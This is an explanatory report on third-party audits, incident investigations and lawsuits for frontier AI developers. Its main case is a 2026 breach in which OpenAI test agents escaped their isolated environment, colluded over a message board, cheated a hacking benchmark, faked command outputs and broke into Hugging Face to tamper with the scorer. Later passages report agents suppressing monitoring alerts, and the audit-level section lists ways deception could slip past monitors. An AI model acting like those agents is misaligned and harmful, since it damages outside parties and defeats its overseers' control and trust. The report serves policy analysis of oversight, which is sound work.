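# Third-party audits and incident disputes for frontier AI developers: who demands them, and which designs get used

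## What third-party audits and dispute mechanisms are, and why anyone would demand them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They mostly test their own models, write their own safety policies and publish their own accounts of the tests. In a third-party audit, an outside body checks such claims by examining non-public information and judging it against a stated standard. A dispute mechanism is a procedure, such as a lawsuit or an arbitration, for settling what a developer owes to someone its systems have harmed.

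Calls for third-party audits and dispute mechanisms grew in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that by late November, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors and California had sued it. Whether such arrangements bind anyone depends largely on who wants them and what a developer loses by declining.

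### Evaluation, audit, investigation, dispute

An evaluation measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave, such as whether it can write working attack code or whether it deceives its users. Anyone who can query the model can start one, and developers, government institutes and university groups all do. It produces a finding, but the evaluator cannot make the developer act on it. Stephen Casper and three co-authors reviewed 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Policymakers had taken up 40 of a wider set of 211 findings, with binding action in one case. Companies may have fixed some problems quietly, which a search of public documents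 would miss.

An audit examines the company as well as the model, including who approves a release, how well the company guards its model files, and whether staff follow the written policy. At present it starts when the developer signs a contract, and the auditor can compel only what the contract grants. OpenAI's four assessors do something close to an audit, under fairly tight terms. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches staff of Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed more generous terms, with employee-level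 access and a right to publish, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that these too would rest on contract rather than law. An audit produces a report with a stated scope and conclusions, usually in a full version for the company's board and a shorter one for everyone else.

An investigation begins after something has gone wrong and produces an account of what happened and why. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to AI incidents, counted formal investigations in 357 cases, about a third of its sample. Regulators and other government bodies led 220 of them, news organisations 77 and AI companies 72. Regulators can often order a company to hand over records, while journalists can only ask for them. A company investigating itself already has the records, but it also decides what to publish. Figma, a design-software firm, never fully disclosed the results of a review its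 head ordered into an AI feature suspected of copying other designs. European Union law requires providers to investigate incidents themselves but, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report the outcome. Outside investigators may also start too late to get the data they need. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists short or zero data retention among the obstacles, along with investigators' lack of access and technical expertise.

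Deciding a dispute is the only one of these activities that ends with an obligation on someone. The injured party usually starts the process, though a public authority can too. A court can force both sides to produce evidence and can order payment or a change of conduct. Megan Garcia, for example, sued Character AI for negligence after her son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. Arbitration, in which a private decision-maker gives an award that courts will enforce, requires both parties' consent. This is difficult for AI harms because a stranger injured by an AI agent has no contract with the developer, and so no arbitration clause to invoke. The developer must either agree to arbitrate after the injury or commit beforehand to arbitrate with anyone who brings a claim.

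Proposals for AI audits often mention arbitration, but only for disputes between the auditor and the developer over access or cuts to the report. That arbitration does not directly help an injured outsider. Audits can still matter in a later lawsuit, because either side may use an audit report as evidence, and a developer will consider this when deciding whether to give an auditor access.

### How much confidence an audit can give

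*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what such an audit would involve. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes independent audits. Some of those behind the proposal have a stake in it. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, an AI insurer. Some of the co-authors work for Apollo Research and METR, which assess models for developers. AVERI says it is a think tank and is not looking for audit clients.

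Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep, secure access to non-public information. Verification alone would reward a company for claiming very little. They also want auditors to look at the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead. For example, a developer's public chatbot may be well controlled while a more capable model with fewer safeguards runs inside the company.

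Because audits differ so much in depth, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far a sceptical outsider can rely on an audit's results.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Authors' rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
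| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of the model's workings, safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, logs and safety-related communications | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring tools; collusion; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
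| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections, checks on the chips themselves | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They recommend this level because audits that meet it already exist, and they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first. At AAL-1, though, the auditor takes much of what the company states on trust, and the authors concede that some other professions would not call the result an audit.

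The January 2026 paper sets AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. An AAL-2 auditor gathers direct evidence over months, reruns a sample of the company's own tests, and confirms that the model it is examining is the one customers use. The paper predicted that this would be possible by the middle of 2026. It said AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both only with prompt investment. So AAL-2 is roughly the most that a willing developer could hope to buy soon, though the risks might justify more.

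Both recommended levels assume that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. That will satisfy a buyer worried about carelessness, but not a government that suspects a hidden training run. The authors accept that a very sceptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 where the stakes are highest. Existing laws mostly require developers to have some safety policy but set few requirements for its contents, so an AAL-2 audit could establish with fair confidence that a company follows a weak policy. Audit findings also go out of date quickly. According to a summary of Jacek Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

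### Who might demand one

Governments are responsible for public safety and national security, and they have the most power to demand audits because only they can make an audit a legal condition of doing business. They can also require audits in their own purchasing rules, a milder step that Brundage and colleagues favour as a start, though it doesn't affect developers that sell nothing to governments. Governments tend to lack technical staff, so Brundage and colleagues want private firms to perform the audits under public supervision, as happens with company accounts.

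Businesses that build on a faulty model may lose data or money, and a court may later find that they were negligent to deploy it. They can make an audit a condition of buying, and insurers can add to the pressure by charging less to cover businesses that use audited models. Investors may lose their capital if an accident or a lawsuit damages the developer. They can set conditions before they invest and may vote afterwards, though votes achieve little where one owner controls the company.

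The public bears whatever harm falls outside all these contracts. Polls cited by Brundage and colleagues suggest that Americans prefer evaluation by independent experts to self-assessment by the companies, and even to direct testing by government. But the public's means of applying pressure (elections, press attention, lawsuits after the event) are slow and work mostly by influencing one of the other three. Legislators can also limit these means. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the EU's AI Act gives citizens no right to sue under it.

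Customers look like the most promising source of pressure because they can act without waiting for legislation, but much of the harm people fear from frontier AI would fall on people who aren't customers. A bank whose AI assistant leaks account details has suffered a loss and will want to know how the supplier tests its models. If the same model helps a fraudster rob people who bank elsewhere, the bank's assistant still works as well as before, and pressing the supplier about testing would use the bank's time and bargaining power to protect other people.

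Research on corporate misconduct supports this. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examined the share prices of firms penalised by British financial regulators. It found reputational losses of nearly nine times the fine, but only where the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. Where it had hurt third parties, an earlier draft (2011) reported that news of the fine had, if anything, a weakly positive effect on the share price. Pollution shows much the same pattern. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that American firms that broke environmental law lost market value roughly equal to their legal penalties, which leaves little over for damage to reputation. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the work on newer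 data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

None of these firms made AI, and the parallel is imperfect. A customer who reads that a supplier's agent broke into another company may reasonably wonder whether it will be next, and so treat harm to a stranger as evidence about the product. A customer that expects to be sued over harm to outsiders also has a reason to care about that harm. Still, the studies give no reason to expect markets to punish such harm on their own. In a column for VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded that regulators should set much higher penalties when the victims are third parties.

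### The developer's choice

A small model shows how these pressures meet in one decision. Suppose a developer thinks that an audit will produce a bad finding with probability *p*. A bad finding costs it *L*, in lost sales, lawsuits or delayed releases. A clean report brings a gain *g*, and the audit itself costs *c*. Accepting the audit is then worth

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* − *c*

on average. Refusing is worth −*s*, where *s* is the cost of refusal: whatever the developer loses by declining, such as customers, insurance cover, legal permission or trust.

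Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer puts its chance of a bad finding at *p* = 0.2, and that a good finding would gain it *g* = 100, a bad one would lose it *L* = 500, and the auditor's fee is *c* = 10. Accepting the audit is worth 80 − 100 − 10 = −30, so the developer accepts only if refusing would lose it more than 30. The fee has little effect, since doubling it only raises that threshold to 40. The chance of a bad finding matters more. At *p* = 0.1, the developer would gain 30 from the audit and volunteer without any pressure. If refusal has no consequences, only developers with *p* below 0.15 gain from volunteering, so voluntary audits tend to attract the developers that least need them.

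Harm to strangers widens the gap. If customers care little about it, they will pay little for a clean report. If *g* falls from 100 to 20 and *L* stays at 500, because the developer still faces lawsuits and regulators, accepting is worth −94. Customers who do not care about the harm will not make refusal cost that much either, so the law is the most likely source of that cost.

The sum can also be positive because *L* is smaller than it looks. An audit may catch a fault before it causes an expensive accident, a benefit that Brundage and colleagues stress. If early discovery saves 200 of the 500, accepting is worth 10. The developer can also shrink *L* by controlling what the auditor publishes, though this is less welcome. If it can hold back enough to halve the loss, accepting is worth 20, and it will willingly agree to an audit from which outsiders learn less.

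Reputation is one source of *s*, but it depends entirely on what outsiders infer from a refusal. If customers know that audits are available and that developers with a risk below 0.15 get them, they will suspect that a developer without a report is above 0.15, and some will leave. Once their leaving costs such a developer 30, every developer with *p* up to 0.2 prefers to be audited, and customers will suspect those still without a report of even higher risk.

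The chain starts only if someone expects a report. Most assessments take place under confidential contracts, and developers do not always name the outside evaluators they use. A missing report might mean that the developer refused an assessment, that nobody asked for one, or that an assessor finished the work but could not publish it. Customers cannot tell which of these happened, so they have no reason to punish the developer for a missing report.

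Some proposals try to create the expectation directly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without good reason, as financial auditing standards already provide, but that applies only once an audit is under way. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) starts before that stage, proposing an independent body that would read developers' answers about who controls their systems and judge whether the answers hold up. The body would have no power to stop a developer, but it would make it visible when one goes ahead without an answer. Under the term sheet, the body would dissolve and announce its dissolution if no laboratory or fund had taken part after two years.

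## The Hugging Face breach: who investigated it and who took it to court

In July 2026, OpenAI tested experimental AI agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an environment cut off from the internet. Many instead found a way to exchange messages, helped each other cheat, and reached the internet. Hundreds then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

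The agents began exchanging messages on 8 July, and the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI announced this the next day (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and the non-profit research groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate report on how the agents had behaved.

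OpenAI maintains that it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

### What METR and Redwood could examine

METR had publicly asked for this kind of investigation about a week after OpenAI's announcement, when it urged AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR wanted to know what motivated the agents and how their training had produced those motives. METR argued that independent researchers should ideally do this work, or at least review it.

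Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood conducted a fairly small investigation at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, according to their report, which the research blog beSpacific republished as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment from OpenAI. They had no legal powers, so their access and the questions they could pursue depended on an agreement with the company. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

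OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the reasoning the agents wrote before acting, and arranged conversations with its staff. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reporting that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

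The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to get away with cheating on ExploitGym. They had found a way to cheat within hours, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if it saw that they had cheated, so they spent several days making the cheating look legitimate. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Other agents wanted the solutions to particular tasks, or passwords and computing resources that the group could share.

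This account relies largely on what the agents wrote about themselves, and some of what they wrote was false. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent faked a command's output. Greenblatt reports that all the fakes the team saw were easily noticed trials, that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that the team saw no successful change to the original record in the transcripts it had. That makes the account of the motive fairly credible, but the team could look for tampering only in the material OpenAI supplied.

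Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had not released. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for roughly 5% of it. An outside researcher could have tested a released model without OpenAI's permission, but could only get access to the unreleased one through the company.

The agreement also barred the investigators from assessing whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into the systems they attacked, how well OpenAI had investigated, or whether its planned fixes would help. OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July. At the Black Hat security conference, it had described agents using unauthorised message boards during training since May and compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, but the agreement covered neither. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and their work did not include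 checking its claims.

Six days is shorter than even Brundage and colleagues' lowest level of audit, which takes weeks to a few months. Greenblatt nonetheless called the access an excellent precedent for independent investigation, and it is one compared with no access. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for setting very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents with legal powers, and thought legislation might have to require such access for serious incidents.

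The complaint about credit has some basis. When California sued, OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri listed the publication of "detailed technical and independent reports" among the steps the company had taken since the breach. Those reports show that OpenAI let outsiders see embarrassing material. But the METR and Redwood report is not evidence that OpenAI's safeguards work, because the investigators never examined them.

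### Officials ask for answers

A coalition of state attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, before the report appeared. They faulted the company for failing to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They also asserted that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI is not obliged to answer the letter, but it has good reason to, because each signatory can go to court.

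In September, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Senator Josh Hawley had begun an inquiry into the breach. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection regulator, has a wider investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, an official confirmed to Reuters (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios reported that the commission's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach cannot have prompted it. A Senate inquiry can bring documents to light and lead to legislation, and the commission can seek court orders against deceptive practices, but neither inquiry was set up to decide what OpenAI owes Hugging Face.

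OpenAI's models had also accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. In late September, the press reported that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government healthcare database. METR and Redwood could not have covered this because their agreement excluded the earlier incidents.

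Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, allege similar incidents, some involving other developers, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), posted on 12 November. They say AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and got around a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. The sources they cite attribute the last two to Anthropic's models. The groups are asking a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

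None of those groups runs the library or the police department. California's unfair competition law lets private parties sue only if they lost money or property because of the conduct at issue, so the groups may have to argue that they can sue at all. The state does not have to meet that requirement.

### California's case

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had a binding agreement with OpenAI that included security commitments, which he had obtained in return for clearing the company's restructuring in 2025. One commitment was an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. The committee is not a third-party auditor because it is part of OpenAI, and it did not prevent the breach.

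Bonta opened a formal investigation and then served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates the subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK dates it to October. There may have been one in each month, since the state refers to "subpoenas". On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI Group PBC and OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind it, in San Francisco Superior Court.

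The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Pusateri replied that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so. If the state is right, its subpoenas produced less information about the agents' behaviour than METR and Redwood received by agreement. A lawsuit improves the state's position because a judge can penalise a party that withholds evidence.

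The subpoenas did produce some information. The state says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reported that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. Bonta has spoken of "80 known incidents", but the figure comes from OpenAI's own reports to his office and, as IBTimes UK points out, does not mean 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that briefly reached a website it shouldn't have and a swarm of agents that broke into a company might each count as one loss of control. The state says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about the full set of incidents, so outsiders cannot tell how many resembled the Hugging Face attack.

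One of the state's two legal claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it removed safeguards from experimental models and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. Much of this claim depends on those assurances. A developer that had promised nothing about its test environments would be harder to accuse of deception, though the state could still call its conduct unfair or unlawful.

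The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. This claim doesn't depend on any promise, but the state has to explain how a break-in at one company harmed the public at large. It cites the risk to everyone else with a computer on the internet, including hospitals, power grids and banks. It also has to persuade the court that the harm outweighs the social value of the testing. OpenAI could reply that somebody has to test whether models can hack before they are released, which is what ExploitGym is for. The state argues that the company could have run the same tests in a properly closed environment with someone watching.

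A lot therefore depends on what OpenAI knew before July and how easily it could have done better. The state calls the attack entirely foreseeable and cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. OpenAI's Black Hat presentation lends some support to the state's case because it described unauthorised message boards in use from May. The METR and Redwood report is of limited use here. The investigators found, as the state alleges, that hundreds of agents took part, but they had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring were adequate.

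Boone reports that Bonta's lawsuit also cites two later disclosures by OpenAI. In October, the company reported that agents deployed internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that publishing less is safer. In the terms of the earlier model, lawsuits like this raise *L*, the cost of a bad finding. But the state also holds OpenAI's alleged secrecy against it, so refusal carries a risk too. Which effect is stronger will depend on whether the court punishes the secrecy.

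OpenAI's main public reply is that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems also hacked into places they shouldn't have. That may help OpenAI argue that containing such agents is difficult and that its precautions were normal for the industry. But it would not show that those precautions were good enough, and other developers' failures could also suggest that the whole industry tests its models carelessly.

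The state wants injunctions, the return of money or property acquired through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control against both named defendants, they would together owe $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted each user misled by a safety promise, a million such users would bring the total to $5 billion.

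An injunction could change more than the penalties would. A judge could order OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in properly isolated environments, but couldn't easily check whether engineers had complied. Courts often appoint an outside monitor to check compliance and report back. IBTimes UK doesn't mention a monitor in its account of the remedies, but California law lets a court make whatever orders are necessary to prevent unfair competition, which could include appointing one. Unlike METR and Redwood, a court-appointed monitor would not have to negotiate with OpenAI over which questions it could ask.

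When IBTimes UK reported on the state's case against OpenAI after it was filed, no court had ruled on whether the company broke the law or created a nuisance. The state is still gathering evidence, and its lawyers have asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. Their request could matter if the state is right that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

### What Hugging Face itself could do

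California's suit would do little for Hugging Face directly. NPR says the state is seeking damages, but the title of the complaint lists only abatement (removing the nuisance), an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. The civil penalties would go to public funds. Returning money or property would help people from whom OpenAI acquired something, but Hugging Face's losses are presumably mostly system cleanup, staff time and lost trust. Hugging Face would need to bring its own claim to recover those losses.

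American law offers several grounds for a lawsuit, each with a difficulty. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a company to sue someone who intentionally gets into its computers without authorisation, provided the losses reach $5,000 within a year. Hugging Face could probably show the losses easily but would have difficulty showing intent. OpenAI has said that "no human directed" the agents' actions. If a court accepts this, Hugging Face would have to argue that an agent's intent counts as its developer's, a question that had not arisen when the statute was written in the 1980s.

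To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would not have to prove intent, only that OpenAI was careless and that the carelessness caused it harm. But in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a leaking gas store could not recover purely financial losses through negligence. Hugging Face would therefore want to show that the agents damaged its systems or data, and OpenAI would probably dispute that this counts as property damage. Hugging Face could also sue over a public nuisance if it suffered a special injury, different from the public's. It has a better claim to such an injury than anyone else because it is the company the agents broke into.

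A lack of evidence would be less of an obstacle for Hugging Face than for most victims of AI incidents. The company has its own records of the attack, OpenAI has admitted that its agents were responsible, and METR and Redwood have published an account of how many agents took part and why. Hugging Face lacks evidence about OpenAI's precautions, but anything California obtains and makes public about them would help.

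It is less clear whether Hugging Face has asked for compensation. Boone's report on the California suit says at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over its chatbot, but it mentions no suit by Hugging Face. A private settlement could have left no court record. In public, the company's head, Clément Delangue, sounded more surprised than inclined to sue. He told an interviewer on 2 August that the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

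Hugging Face also had commercial reasons to avoid a fight, and these grew in September, when Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion, as The Next Web reported in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (2026). A company normally keeps its legal claims when another company buys its shares, so the purchase need not end a claim against OpenAI, but it gives Nvidia control over whether to pursue it. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and sells it the chips it trains its models on, so Nvidia could lose far more from a relationship damaged by a public trial than it would win in compensation. It therefore has strong reasons to settle quietly or drop the matter. Nvidia could ask for an outside audit of OpenAI's test environments as part of a settlement, but the results might not be shared with anyone else.

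Both companies are based in the United States, so Hugging Face can sue OpenAI in US courts whether or not OpenAI agrees. They may not have agreed in advance to a private forum, such as arbitration. OpenAI publishes some of its models on Hugging Face, so it has an account there and has presumably accepted the site's terms. Whether those terms cover a break-in by agents under test, on machines unrelated to the account, depends on their wording.

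The agents may have agreed to the terms themselves. In one transcript, an agent says that another probably controls a particular Hugging Face account. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which California has adopted, recognises contracts that software makes without any human reviewing the terms. However, its drafters had automated ordering in mind in 1999, and a court might well refuse to treat an account used for a break-in as evidence of consent. OpenAI could also hardly rely on a clause its agents had accepted while insisting that it had not authorised anything they did.

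The agents' other victims are in a weaker position. A university library or a police department may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit that takes years. The Australian government has the resources to sue, but it would have to do so in California, or win in Australia and then ask an American court to recognise the judgment. Arbitration could be cheaper and quicker for all of them, but the developer would have to agree to it, and they have little leverage to secure that agreement.

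## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly the access of an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made the same promise, describing it as "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio. No law required either promise. Later that month, both companies made a looser commitment, in a voluntary White House accord, to work with external auditors or evaluators.

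Employee-level access would let an evaluator find problems that nobody had thought to mention. An employee can read internal discussions, look up the results of a training run, and ask a colleague why the team dropped a test. METR and Redwood had no such access when they investigated the Hugging Face breach, and spent six days working largely from transcripts that OpenAI supplied. By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI both had evaluators in place or under contract, but on quite different terms.

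### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish all the relevant material, because some is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Evaluators are supposed to see the unpublished material and tell the public what they conclude.

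METR has the widest access. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

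METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This gives Anthropic some reason to redact sparingly, because a public dispute over a redaction could attract more attention than the redacted information would have.

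Press accounts differ on whether METR can see customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. CNA listed all three as off limits to METR, but an earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, described them as examples of what Anthropic could redact. If METR can see a design detail but not publish it, METR can still take it into account and warn readers that a conclusion depends on it. Without seeing the detail, METR may not know what it has missed.

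METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. Those at the middle level receive less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish anything. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review. Waiting until then may be sensible caution with a new partner, but the prospect of better terms also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic in its first full review.

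### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the announcement at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and reports that assessors get some of the internal resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. Each assessor therefore starts with an agreed task and gets access to match, whereas an employee-level evaluator would have access from the start and could then decide what looked worrying.

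Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the other subjects.

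METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run and will see saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and OpenAI's monitoring records. METR may well examine this run in more detail than a general reviewer would have time for, but it will need a new agreement to pursue a suspected problem in a different run. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, which will cover the company's monitoring.

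Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The fourth assessor, Transluce, is a non-profit that builds tools for studying AI systems. All four can publish findings after OpenAI removes confidential information.

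METR's agreement with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI involve the same number of people, which makes the other differences easier to see.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Duration | Under way since October 2026 | Four months |
| Systems | Internal tools and systems roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, including unreleased ones; relevant training data, test results and monitoring systems |
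| People | Employees, whom Anthropic encourages to share information as with colleagues | Employees on an approved list; Apollo can ask to speak to others |
| Who pays | METR's donors | Unclear |
| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports; extra conditions on anything learned from employees |
| Permitted redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
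| Can the assessor say so? | Yes, and it can dispute the redaction | Yes, and it can explain how the redaction affects its conclusions |

The extra conditions amount to an attestation rule. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the company switched off a monitoring tool for a week. If Apollo has the monitoring records, it can check them and publish what it finds. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish the account.

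There is a reasonable case for some such rule, because employees can be mistaken or pass on rumours, and financial auditors also look for evidence beyond what staff tell them. But OpenAI decides which statements to confirm, so the rule works least well for facts that only employees know, which is where an assessor most needs it. And if an engineer isn't on the approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI, which would then probably learn who had wanted to talk.

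### The dismissals and the complaint about access

In October, OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had broken the company's policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to a report that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face breach.

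Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this characterisation and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors, was finalising contracts with them, and considered close work with independent safety organisations central to its approach.

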